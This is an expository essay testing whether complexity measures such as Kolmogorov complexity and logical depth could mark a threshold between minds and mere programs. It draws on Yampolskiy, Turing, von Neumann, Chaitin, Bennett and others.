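# Complexity measures as thresholds between minds and mere programs

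## What a complexity threshold for minds would have to do

A complexity measure assigns an object a number according to how hard the object is to describe, produce or separate into independent parts. Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x. Logical depth is the time a computer needs to produce an object from a shortest or nearly shortest description. Effective complexity and sophistication measure the length of a description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random details. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much constraint among a system's parts is lost when the system is cut at its weakest point.

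Only the last of these was designed to measure consciousness. The other four were designed to measure randomness or organisation in general, not to test whether a high score goes with having a mind. A complexity threshold is still an appealing idea, because a brain and a pocket calculator both take in signals, change their internal state and give out other signals, and one obvious difference between them is that the brain is vastly more complicated. Perhaps a system that scores above a certain value on some measure counts as a mind, and one that scores below it is a mere program.

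### Minds as numbers

Any program is a finite text, which a computer stores as a string of zeros and ones. The string can also be read as an integer in binary. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program given to it as input; an ordinary laptop would be one if its memory could grow without limit. One can imagine listing every string, shortest first, and running each on a universal machine. Most would stop at once on a meaningless instruction or do nothing of interest. A few would be calculators or chess programs. If a human mind could run on a computer, then some string very far down the list would be a human mind when run.

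The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, takes this picture literally. If materialism is true, he argues, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and such simulations are programs like any other. The space of all minds is then the space of programs that would show intelligence if properly embodied, whether in a physical body or in a simulated environment. He requires embodiment because "a string is not a mind" and something has to run it. He defines a mind as an instantiated intelligence with a knowledge base about its environment, and sets aside the view that all matter, including rocks, has mind-like properties.

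He then proves that there are infinitely many minds. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1. If one distinct fact is enough to make a distinct mind, he can repeat this forever. The resulting set is infinite but does not include every integer, since most integers presumably do not encode minds. The same method also produces infinitely many non-minds, because we can store N in a spreadsheet cell, copy the file, and store N + 1 in the copy. Both sets contain arbitrarily long programs, so length alone cannot distinguish minds from non-minds.

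An ordered list of minds has a first member, so some mind is the smallest. Yampolskiy's candidate is a very simple universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a theoretical model of a computer, with a few internal states, a table of instructions and a head that reads a tape one square at a time. Each instruction covers one combination of state and symbol and fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. One universal machine with four states and six symbols needs instructions for only 22 of the 24 possible combinations. Yampolskiy reports that nobody had found a simpler universal machine of the standard type.

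The word "standard" matters because a machine can be universal in a looser sense, in which (roughly) its tape may start with an endlessly repeating pattern instead of blanks. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) presents a machine of this kind with two states and four symbols, hence at most eight instructions. Even among standard machines, which one is smallest depends on what one counts. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) lists one with 24 states and two symbols and another with two states and 18 symbols. The length of the written table also depends on the encoding, as *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) points out, having arrived at a minimum of 54 letters for a machine with six states, four symbols and 23 instructions.

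A more serious doubt is whether such a machine is a mind. Yampolskiy claims only that if a universal machine is a type of mind, this one is a very small mind. With an empty tape, the machine contains no knowledge of any environment, so it seems to fail his own definition. If the tape holds a program for a human mind, the whole may well be a mind, but nearly all the complexity is then on the tape, and the 22 instructions account for a negligible part of it.

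A mind's place on Yampolskiy's list reflects the numerical value of its string, which is a poor guide to how complex its design is. The number 10¹³ is large but has a very short description, while a number made of 10,000 random digits has no short description. Yampolskiy therefore suggests measuring the complexity of a mind's design by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, and explicitly separates this from the mind's abilities.

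Yampolskiy uses K to describe strings already identified as minds, not to test whether a string is a mind. His recipe for generating all minds starts with an integer, checks whether it encodes a mind, keeps or discards it, and moves on to the next. He acknowledges that the check is the hard part. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy therefore puts an arbitrary time limit on the check. The limit will presumably miss slow minds, and his account includes infinitely many of them, because a second version of his infinity proof adds an ever longer delay after each computational step.

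### Sloman's many boundaries

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman described the same space and drew a different conclusion. As Yampolskiy summarises it, Sloman held that the space has many discontinuities, and is neither a continuum nor split into things with minds and things without them. He wanted researchers to stop trying to divide the universe in two and to study how behaving systems resemble one another and how they differ. Yampolskiy extracts fifteen properties from the essay for sorting such systems, one of which is "complexity of stored instructions". Some concern construction, such as whether a system is serial or parallel, fixed or re-programmable. Others concern what the system can do, such as model other agents, draw logical inferences, postpone a goal, or have motives about its own motives.

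In a later restatement, Sloman describes a space of possible designs and a space of possible sets of requirements, which he calls niches. Evaluating a design against a niche produces an analysis of trade-offs along several dimensions and "will not generally yield a Yes/No decision." He still expects sharp breaks in both spaces.

On Sloman's picture there are many real boundaries, running in different directions, and a system can be past one but not another. An ant copes with its surroundings but probably proves no theorems, while a theorem prover only proves theorems. This is a harder objection for a complexity threshold than the familiar complaint that the differences between systems are all gradual, because someone who believes in smooth gradation can still accept a single scale. A defender of thresholds can answer that one boundary might matter more than the others, and that a good measure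 might happen to follow it. That could be true, but any measure that returns a single number will rank the ant and the theorem prover, whether or not there is a fact about which should rank higher.

Interest in mapping the space continues. The synopsis of a June 2026 talk from AISB (2026), a British society for the study of artificial intelligence, recommends charting the properties of mind without giving priority to the human case, and connects this to questions about animal rights, sentient AI and communication with aliens.

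### The idea of a critical size

The idea that something new begins at a critical level of complexity is older than all five measures. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann, lecturing on automata at the University of Illinois, described a puzzle. Organisms copy themselves, and over time they have evolved into far more elaborate ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and this seems to be true of machines in general, because a machine that builds another needs a complete description of the product as well as rules for assembling it.

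Von Neumann thought both observations were right, but for automata of different sizes. Below some minimum number of parts, an automaton can build only simpler automata. Above it, an automaton can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process can become explosive. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for automata made from one or two dozen kinds of elementary part, but he had no good estimate and warned that the figure depends on how one defines the parts.

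Von Neumann proposed this threshold for reproduction, not for minds. Unlike most later measures, his notion of complication concerned how involved an object's purposive operations are, or what it has the potential to do, and he granted that nobody yet knew how to measure that. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* has since made the idea exact. It gives each entity a "generation rank", which in most cases falls strictly from parent to descendant. An entity can escape this decline if and only if its own rank meets a certain threshold. A threshold for minds would ideally have the same "if and only if" form. Such a result was possible for reproduction because there is an independent way to tell the two sides of the line apart, namely whether the descendants degenerate, but the independent criterion for minds is still in dispute.

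In the same lectures, von Neumann described a second threshold, which he credited to Alan Turing. A machine that is too simple cannot perform certain operations, whatever instructions it receives, but at a definite, finite level of complexity, a machine with suitable instructions can do anything that any automaton can do. This ability is called universality, and the 22-instruction machine shows that it requires little complexity.

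Turing's remarks on critical size concern a different threshold, based on how many ideas a mind produces in response to one it is given. Turing (1950) was replying to the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical, and in these one idea may lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

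Turing's threshold separates dull minds from fertile ones, though readers sometimes misremember the passage as claiming that mind appears at a certain complexity. He places animals "very definitely" below the threshold and still speaks of their minds. He names no quantity that corresponds to the pile's size, and he doesn't claim that the passage is a convincing argument, calling it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

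The philosopher J. R. Lucas extended this idea to having a mind at all. His 1961 article "Minds, Machines and Gödel" argues that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that the human mind is not a Turing machine. The argument has met numerous objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Towards the end of the article, Lucas discusses the atomic pile analogy and concedes that complexity often does introduce qualitative differences. Above some level of complexity, he says, a machine might cease to be predictable, even in principle, and begin to have a mind of its own. It would then no longer be a machine in his sense, because nobody could predict what it would do from its construction and the initial state of its parts.

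Lucas defines anything that crosses the threshold as no longer a machine, so no discovery about very complex machines could count against him. This also means that a deterministic program never crosses it, however large it grows, since each step follows from the program and the current state. Practical unpredictability is easy to achieve, even in a program nobody would call a mind. Turing had put such a program on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

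### Which minds, and the complexity of what

"Mind" can mean two things that a threshold might try to pick out. One is an intelligent agent, a system that knows about its surroundings and acts well in them, which is close to Yampolskiy's definition. The other is a conscious subject. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* gives the usual formula for this, that there is something it feels like to be the system.

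People are both agents and subjects, but it is an open question whether the two must go together. The roboticist Murray Shanahan, in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), is inclined to think that general intelligence does not require consciousness. He can imagine an AI that is clearly aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer. Godfrey-Smith remarks that the older philosophical notion of qualia left room for a very diffuse feeling in systems that nobody would ordinarily describe as conscious. If either possibility is real, a cutoff that is right for agents will be wrong for subjects, and an argument that switches between the two without saying so will prove nothing about either.

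There is a similar looseness in "the complexity of a program". Four different objects might be under measurement.

The first is the program's text, the string on Yampolskiy's list. Another is the system's momentary state, such as everything in memory at an instant or which neurons are firing. The two can differ enormously in complexity. Turing proposed building a child's mind rather than an adult's, and hoped it would resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Its program would be short, but after some years of education its memory would hold a great deal. Yampolskiy gives the similar example of identical twins, who start from the same blueprint and end up with distinct minds.

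A third object is input-output behaviour, the complete record of which inputs lead to which outputs. The Manchester program had a short text, but an observer could find no pattern in its behaviour. Rice's theorem implies that if being a mind depends only on what a program computes, no mechanical test on program texts can get every case right. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test if being a mind depends on how the program is written or how it runs, though some other difficulty might.

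The last is the running causal process, meaning which parts change which other parts as the system operates. *Minds and Material Composition* uses a thought experiment to separate this process from the sequence of states. Suppose a central device signals each neuron in a collection, making it fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. The pattern of activity is the same, but the neurons no longer trigger one another, any more than the bulbs in a theatre marquee do. A measure that uses only a record of the firing must give both arrangements the same score. Integrated information depends on causal influence among parts, so it can give them different scores. The other four measures apply to strings, which could be a program's text, a snapshot of its state or a transcript of its behaviour, so someone who applies them to "a mind" has to say which of these is being measured.

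### What a cutoff claims

Suppose all this is settled, and call the measure m and the cutoff c. Scoring above c is *necessary* for being a mind if every mind scores above c, and *sufficient* if everything that scores above c is a mind. The strong claim is that it is both necessary and sufficient, so that minds are exactly the things that score above c.

A single mind below c refutes the claim that every mind lies above c, and a single non-mind above c refutes the claim that everything above c is a mind. If minds are strings, a necessary cutoff is guaranteed to exist. K takes only whole-number values, so some mind has the lowest K, and any number just below that value is a necessary cutoff. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that one exists. A necessary cutoff is interesting only when it is high enough to exclude things we might otherwise have taken for minds.

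It is harder to find a threshold that is sufficient for a mind than one that is necessary. Turing said he would be surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game required more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. Even if that much were necessary, it would not be sufficient, since he puts the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits, and an encyclopaedia cannot play the game. Storage capacity is a crude measure, and those who propose subtler ones hope to exclude such cases.

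Seven cases are enough to test that hope. Most people would place the brain above the threshold and the first four cases below it. The lookup table and the grid are included because philosophers and scientists disagree about them, and how a measure classifies either one is part of that dispute.

- **A random string:** a million coin tosses written as zeros and ones, with no description much shorter than the string itself.
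- **A crystal:** one small arrangement of atoms, repeated over and over.
- **The digits of pi:** they look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program prints them.
- **A fossil:** an object with a very long history behind it that no longer does anything.
- **A lookup table:** a program that stores a ready answer for every possible input and computes nothing else, so that with a big enough table it could converse exactly as a person does.
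- **A grid of logic gates:** simple switches in a regular lattice, each connected to its neighbours and performing no task that anyone would think clever.
- **A human brain:** a mind in both senses of the word, with a storage capacity that Turing put somewhere between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and von Neumann, who declined to defend the figure, at about 10¹⁶.

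## Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity puts a million coin tosses and the first million binary digits of pi at opposite ends of its scale. Fix a universal machine U, and write |p| for the length in bits of a program p. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

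Kolmogorov complexity (K) doesn't depend on how long the program runs, as long as it finishes. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently between 1964 and 1966. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness. Yampolskiy uses K only to describe minds, and no well-known author defends it as a threshold between minds and mere programs, so that use has to be tested from scratch.

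A program can produce a string of a million zeros from an instruction to print 0 and the number of repetitions. The instruction has a fixed length, and the number takes 20 binary digits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so K is at most about 20 bits plus a constant. The results of a million coin tosses can almost never be described more briefly than by a program that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it, which takes about a million bits. The first million digits of pi need a program that calculates pi, plus 20 bits to specify where to stop. An idealised crystal can be described by one small arrangement of atoms and the number of copies, and a grid of logic gates by one gate, a wiring rule and the lengths of the sides.

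The measure has two versions. In one, the machine can detect where the program ends, and in the other the program has to mark its own end. For a string of a million bits, the two versions differ by a few dozen bits at most, too little to affect any of the arguments below.

The definition depends on U, because a language with a built-in command for pi needs a shorter program for pi than a language without one. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Suppose V is another universal machine, and v is a program that makes U imitate V. If q is the shortest program for x on V, then v followed by q is a program for x on U. Hence

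K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|

where |v| is the same for every x. The argument also works with the machines exchanged, so the two values can never differ by more than a constant. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the construction to a self-extracting archive, which carries its own unpacking program. The theorem puts no limit on the size of the constant, which can swamp the value for short strings, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out, and a cutoff stated in bits shifts along with the choice of machine.

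### Most strings have no short description

The claim that coin tosses almost never have a short program rests on counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs are also strings, and the number of programs shorter than n − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits. So of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than c bits. However long the strings are, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. If a string records a million fair coin tosses, the chance that it can be shortened by more than 100 bits is less than one in 10³⁰.

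Shen imagines a company that advertises a program able to compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. The claim can be disproved by counting, without examining the software, because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own. But counting does not identify which strings are incompressible.

### Why a high value can never be proved

To show that K(x) is small, one only has to produce a short program for x. A systematic search for one runs every program up to roughly the length of x for one step, then two, then three, and so on, recording the shortest program that has printed x so far. The recorded length never rises and eventually reaches K(x), as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains. But nobody can tell when it has reached K(x), because some shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will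 ever stop.

No program can calculate K exactly for every string. Suppose one could, and call it M. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, uses M on each one, and prints the first string whose K is more than a million. Say that M and the search loop together take 10,000 bits. The number one million takes about 40 more if we write it so that the program can tell where it ends. The whole program is then about 10,040 bits long, but it prints a string that, by M's calculation, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so M can't exist. The same argument rules out a longer M, because we can raise the target, and the number of digits in the target grows far more slowly than the target itself.

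Bédard traces this argument to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that can't be described in twenty syllables or fewer" describes that number in nineteen. Shen proves the stronger result that any computable method that never overestimates K has a fixed upper limit on its output, so it cannot give useful lower bounds for very complex strings.

Chaitin applied the same trick to mathematical proof. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, such as standard set theory, and a program can list all its theorems. Suppose this program searches for a theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than L", for some string x, and prints that x. Its length is roughly the length of the theorem-lister plus the digits of L. If L is larger than this total, the program is too short to print a string whose K is greater than L. A system that proves only truths therefore never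 proves such a theorem, although "K(x) is greater than L" is true of all but finitely many strings.

Chaitin, in *The Limits of Mathematics*, dates the result to 1970 and states it in terms of size: N bits of axioms are not enough to exhibit a specific object with complexity greater than N + c, for some constant c. Chaitin (1974) develops the general approach of measuring theorems by the number of bits of axioms they require.

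The constant L is not very large. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the barrier "surprisingly low". Shen roughly estimates that L doesn't exceed 100,000 for most natural choices of system and machine. He says that the result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but that neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. Bédard illustrates the theorem with a figure of 5,000 bits for set theory, but offers it only as a possibility.

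Some indirect evidence suggests that the true figure is in the thousands. bbchallenge's *Logical independence*, a page by an online collaboration on small Turing machines, lists machines whose behaviour standard set theory cannot settle. The smallest known had 7,910 states in May 2016 and 432 in August 2025. If it uses two tape symbols, a 432-state machine has 864 instructions of about 11 bits each, so its table fits in fewer than 10,000 bits. A machine that searches for theorems about K would do something different, but it would probably not be enormously larger.

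Suppose someone sets the threshold for a mind at 10¹⁰ bits, the lower end of Turing's range for the storage capacity of the brain. We could in principle prove that a system falls below this threshold by finding a short enough program. But with our current axioms, we could not prove that any system, including a human brain, lies above it. Stronger axioms raise L, but to reach 10¹⁰ we would have to accept something like 10¹⁰ bits of axioms without proof.

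Even without proof, we are rightly confident that a million coin tosses have a high K, because we know how the string arose and can calculate the odds. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can calculate a suitable L from the axioms of a system, but that no algorithm can then produce, for every system, a string whose complexity is above its L. Coin tosses, by contrast, almost always produce such a string.

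We don't know odds of this kind for a snapshot of a brain. We could try compressing the snapshot with ordinary software, but failure would prove little, because the same software would also fail to find the short program that generates the digits of pi.

### Complex things without minds

Even if we could read off K, a high value would be poor evidence of a mind. The physicist Bennett notes in *Complexity in the Universe* that when a collection of possible states has a concise description, the average K of its members is very close to its statistical entropy. The K of a gas therefore rises with the disorder of its molecules, once we have chosen how finely to record their positions and velocities. A litre of air at room temperature has an entropy of roughly 8 joules per kelvin, or nearly 10²⁴ bits. That is almost a billion times Turing's highest figure for the storage capacity of the brain,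 10¹⁵ bits.

This comparison describes a gas by its molecules and a brain by its memories. If we describe the brain molecule by molecule as well, nearly all its complexity comes from random thermal motion, which a similar weight of warm broth also has. Blending the brain would, if anything, raise its K. Bennett argues more generally that organised objects contain less information than random ones of the same length, because the need to function constrains them, and that the information they do contain reflects "not their organization, but their residual randomness".

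His example is a genome. Many of its details are "frozen accidents" that could just as well have evolved differently, and K measures these, not the organism's fit with its surroundings. Something similar seems true of memory. Memorising a thousand random decimal digits adds about 3,300 bits to any full description of what a person knows. It is far more useful to learn to add numbers of any length, but a very short program can add them.

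An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. If coin tosses set every bit in a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the list of weights almost certainly has a K of about 16 billion bits, and the network does nothing useful. Training the network until it can hold a conversation leaves K about the same or lowers it, because the K of a list can't exceed the list's own length by more than a small constant.

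Programmers usually take a network's starting weights from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small "seed" number into a long list that looks random. An untrained network made this way has a tiny K, though nobody inspecting its weights would see a pattern. Its K can be billions of bits lower than that of an untrained network that looks and behaves the same but got its weights from coin flips. If the training is also deterministic, the K of the finished network is at most the combined length of the training program, the seed and the training data.

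The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He is responding to the argument that a self-improving AI needs a stream of outside information because a closed system cannot raise its own complexity. That argument assumes that a system becomes more capable as its K rises, but he replies that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also raises K.

### Simple programs that contain minds

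K fails in the other direction too, because a very short program can run every other program. It does this in rounds, a method called dovetailing. In round i, it runs every program up to i bits long for i steps. If it ran the programs one after another instead, the first one that never stopped would hold up the rest. A 5,000-bit program first runs in round 5,000 and runs longer in every round after that.

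A program that runs every possible program, a few steps at a time, is little more than a loop around a universal machine, and it might take a few thousand bits in an ordinary programming language. If a human mind can run on a computer, this program will eventually run it and every other computable mind, each for any number of steps. A minimum complexity high enough to exclude this program would therefore exclude a system that contains all of those minds.

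A defender of the cutoff can reply that the program only hosts minds and isn't one itself, so we should measure the hosted mind alone. Specifying one program on the list generally takes as many bits as describing it directly, so a mind isn't simple merely because a simple program runs it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the universe. He supposes that the laws of physics might fit in 500 bits and generate all of space and time, but a description of the Earth alone needs both the laws and directions for finding the Earth. A part can therefore have a much higher K than the whole. The reply is fair, but the defender has to say where a mind begins and ends before K can measure it.

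Some minds have short descriptions. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest-scoring organism of the last generation. That organism might be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program.

The reasoning extends to any test for minds. Suppose a program of t bits examines a string, always gives an answer, and never accepts anything that isn't a mind. It can miss any number of minds, as long as it accepts at least one. A short loop could then feed it every string in turn and print the first one it accepts. That string is a mind, and its K is at most t plus a small constant. So if anyone can write such a test in a million bits, at least one mind has a K not much above a million. Anyone who claims that every mind has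 a K above some high cutoff must therefore also claim that any such test is at least about as long as the cutoff.

A lookup table that imitates a conversational mind has a Kolmogorov complexity at most slightly higher than that of the mind's own program. A short loop can generate the table by running the program on every possible input up to some length and recording the answers. The table might have more entries than the universe has atoms, but the program and the loop together fully describe it.

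### The state of the universe in 202 bits

Yudkowsky's tournament is an instance of a more general result about closed deterministic systems, meaning systems that nothing outside affects and in which each state fixes the next. To print the state at time t, a program needs the rule, the initial state and the number of steps to run. Therefore

K(state at time t) ≤ K(rule) + K(initial state) + log₂ t + small terms

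where the small terms cover the simulator and the few bits that mark where each part ends. The rule and the initial state don't change as time passes, so the only part that grows is log₂ t, the number of binary digits in t. Yudkowsky says that a closed system without true randomness can never increase in K, which is nearly right but ignores these digits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson includes them. Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, considers a system that starts in a simple state and becomes visibly more disordered. If the system is deterministic, its K can rise only logarithmically with time, far more slowly than its entropy appears to rise.

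If the universe were a closed deterministic system that moved in steps of one Planck time, describing its entire present state, including every brain in it, would take only about 202 bits more than describing its laws and initial state. Those extra bits, which would fit in about 25 characters of plain text, specify how many steps have passed. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The Planck time, often treated as the shortest interval at which present-day physics makes sense, is about 5.39 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Dividing the age by the Planck time gives about 8 × 10⁶⁰ steps, and log₂ of that is about 202.

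To describe one brain, we also have to say where it is. The observable universe has room for roughly 10¹⁸⁵ cells one Planck length across, so specifying a position takes about 614 bits. We would then need a program that turns a description of particles into a description of the brain's state. This program might be long, but it would be the same for most human brains.

In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) defines a "mind-state" as an encoding of the state of a brain at one moment. He puts the brain's memory capacity at a petabyte or more, about 10¹⁶ bits, and argues that we should expect a randomly assembled mind-state with human characteristics to have a Kolmogorov complexity K of a similar order. But the shortest description of a mind-state that somebody really had, he argues, consists of a program for the laws of physics, which generates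 the whole of history, and a program that finds and extracts the mind-state from that history. He concludes that the K of such a mind-state is orders of magnitude smaller.

He uses this to work out how much weight a rational agent should give to different mind-states, not to separate minds from non-minds. But the result undermines Kolmogorov complexity as a threshold, because with a cutoff of, say, 10¹² bits, the mind-state assembled at random would count as a mind and no one who has ever lived would.

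The argument depends on determinism, which Leuenberger assumes for simplicity. If quantum events are truly random, then the laws, the initial state and the elapsed time no longer determine the present state, and a program must also list the outcomes of the random events. An event with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit if it leaves a trace. A device that records one such event per second would gain about 31.5 million bits in a year, more than 150,000 times what a deterministic universe would have gained since time began. Aaronson notes that K grows much faster in probabilistic systems, at a polynomial rate.

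The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome occurs in some branch of reality, doesn't help shorten the description of the Earth. The collection of all branches may have a short description, but we would also have to specify which branch we are in. Yudkowsky estimates that finding the Earth among the branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms.

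The Kolmogorov complexity of a real person's brain state might be a tiny fraction of a petabyte or nearly a full petabyte, depending on how random physics is and how many random events have left traces in the brain. Neither factor seems to have much to do with whether the person has a mind. If a good enough pseudorandom generator had always supplied the quantum outcomes, nobody would have noticed, and the complexity of every brain would be far lower.

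The higher a mind's K, the harder the mind would be to replace. If the shortest description of someone's brain state has 10¹⁵ bits, no shorter file could restore that exact state after its loss, because too much of it came from accidents that nobody can derive from general principles. The exact state of a litre of air is even harder to restore, however, so a high K is no evidence of a mind.

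## Logical depth, the computing time behind an object

Charles Bennett based another measure, logical depth, on the running time that Kolmogorov complexity ignores. He observed that some objects carry evidence of a long chain of causes, while others could have formed almost at once. In the abstract of his 1988 paper, which Bédard reprints, he gives a random sequence, a row of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas as examples of trivial objects, and the human body and the digits of pi as examples of objects that contain evidence of "a nontrivial causal history".

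The idea had appeared earlier in another author's article. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), that article described depth as the computational work required to expose a string's "buried redundancy", meaning patterns that are present but take a lot of computation to find. Bennett wanted to understand how matter organises itself and didn't propose depth as a test for minds. Depth is a more promising candidate than K, though, because it gives a million coin tosses a low score.

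### Two definitions

Bennett treats the programs that print a string x as rival explanations of how x came about. By Occam's razor, the shortest program is the most plausible explanation, so its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x.

His first, tentative definition simply took the running time of the shortest program. But suppose the shortest program for x has 5,000 bits and runs for 10³⁰ steps, while another program of 5,003 bits prints x in a million steps. Three bits are a weak reason to believe in the slower history. The usual definition therefore allows some slack, s:

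depth_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here T(p) is the number of steps p runs for. Bennett words the definition slightly differently in his later essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, where x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Each of those bits counts as an ad hoc assumption in the faster program's explanation of x.

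The depth can depend heavily on s. In the example above, it is 10³⁰ steps if s is 2 and at most a million if s is 3. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) adds that with little slack, a small change to the string or the computer can also alter the depth drastically, and that more slack makes the measure more robust.

The other definition uses probability. Imagine feeding U coin tosses in place of a program, on the version of the machine that can detect where a program ends. A particular program p then comes up with a chance of one in 2^|p|. Let P(x) be the total probability that the machine prints x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

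P_t(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b = 20, less than a millionth of the total probability of x comes from programs that finish within t steps. Bennett compares this to a statistical test in which we can reject the hypothesis that x arose in fewer than t steps, because it is less likely than getting b tails in a row. He mentions that the two definitions might disagree about objects with many fast programs but no single short one, although nobody had proved that such objects exist.

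Depth also depends more on the choice of universal machine than K does. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to K, but it can raise a running time to a power. In Bennett's example, one machine might need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t. A cutoff of 10²⁰ steps on one machine could then correspond to about 10⁴⁰ on another.

### Random strings, repetitive strings and pi

A million coin tosses are shallow, because the program that prints them is nearly the shortest one and finishes in about a million steps. A million zeros are also shallow, because their shortest program is a tiny loop that takes about as many steps. A string that alternates zeros with random bits is shallow too, as are an idealised crystal and a regular grid of logic gates.

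No program can print a string in fewer steps than the string has digits, so a row of 10²⁰ zeros would count as deep under a fixed cutoff of 10²⁰ steps. A sensible cutoff would have to count a string as deep only if its computing time is far longer than the time needed just to print it.

The second million digits of pi are Bennett's example of a string that might be deep. They look random, and no known program for them is both short and fast. A short, slow program can calculate two million digits and print only the second million. The string is deep only if no short program gets to those digits much faster, and Bennett notes that no one has ruled one out. Even if no shortcut exists, the depth is modest. A laptop can calculate two million digits of pi in a few seconds, using perhaps 10¹⁰ operations to produce a string of about 3.3 million bits.

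The infinite expansion of pi is shallow. An infinite sequence is deep only if the time needed to compute its initial segments eventually exceeds every computable limit. As *A General Notion of Useful Information* (2009) recounts, Bennett showed that neither sequences generated by a program nor random sequences are deep in this sense.

Bennett proved that some finite strings are deep by constructing them. For strings of N = 10,000 bits, a short program simulates every possible computation for up to 2ᴺ steps, adds up the probability that each N-bit string receives from them, and prints the first string whose total is below 2^(−N/2), here 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Such a string must exist, because there are 2ᴺ strings and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. The program that finds the string also produces it, and might take 3,000 bits, plus a few more to specify N. So the string's total probability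 is at least about 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and the share that comes from computations of up to 2ᴺ steps is below about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

The resulting string would fit in 1,250 bytes, and its depth is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. Updating every Planck-sized cell of the observable universe once in every Planck time since the Big Bang would take only about 10²⁴⁶ operations. If such a simulation could reproduce a brain, then no brain is nearly as deep as this string. Bennett calls the construction "utterly nonphysical" because nobody could run the program, but it shows that extreme depth doesn't require a mind.

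We can prove that an object's K is low but not, beyond a certain point, that it is high. For depth, roughly the reverse is true. To prove that x is deep, we could run every program for d steps, collect the ones that print x, and find a way to compress each of them by s bits. The proof exists, though finding it this way takes exponential time. To prove that x is shallow, we need a fast program that prints x and can't be compressed much, and Chaitin's theorem prevents us from proving that a long program can't be compressed much. So we could in principle show that a complicated system lies above a depth cutoff, but not that it lies below the cutoff and is therefore a mere program.

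*Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a way to estimate depth by timing how long ordinary software takes to unpack a compressed file. But such software does not detect the pattern in the digits of pi, so it would unpack them as quickly as a record of coin tosses.

### The slow growth law

Bennett's main argument for depth is that it obeys what he calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability.

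The law follows from his definition. Suppose a short program f quickly turns y into x, and x is deep. If p is any fast program that prints y, then running p and then f prints x quickly, so p and f together must be compressible by about s bits. Since f is short, nearly all of that saving has to come from p. The same holds for every fast program that prints y, so y was already deep. The law is approximate because running times are exact only up to a power and the argument loses a few bits of significance.

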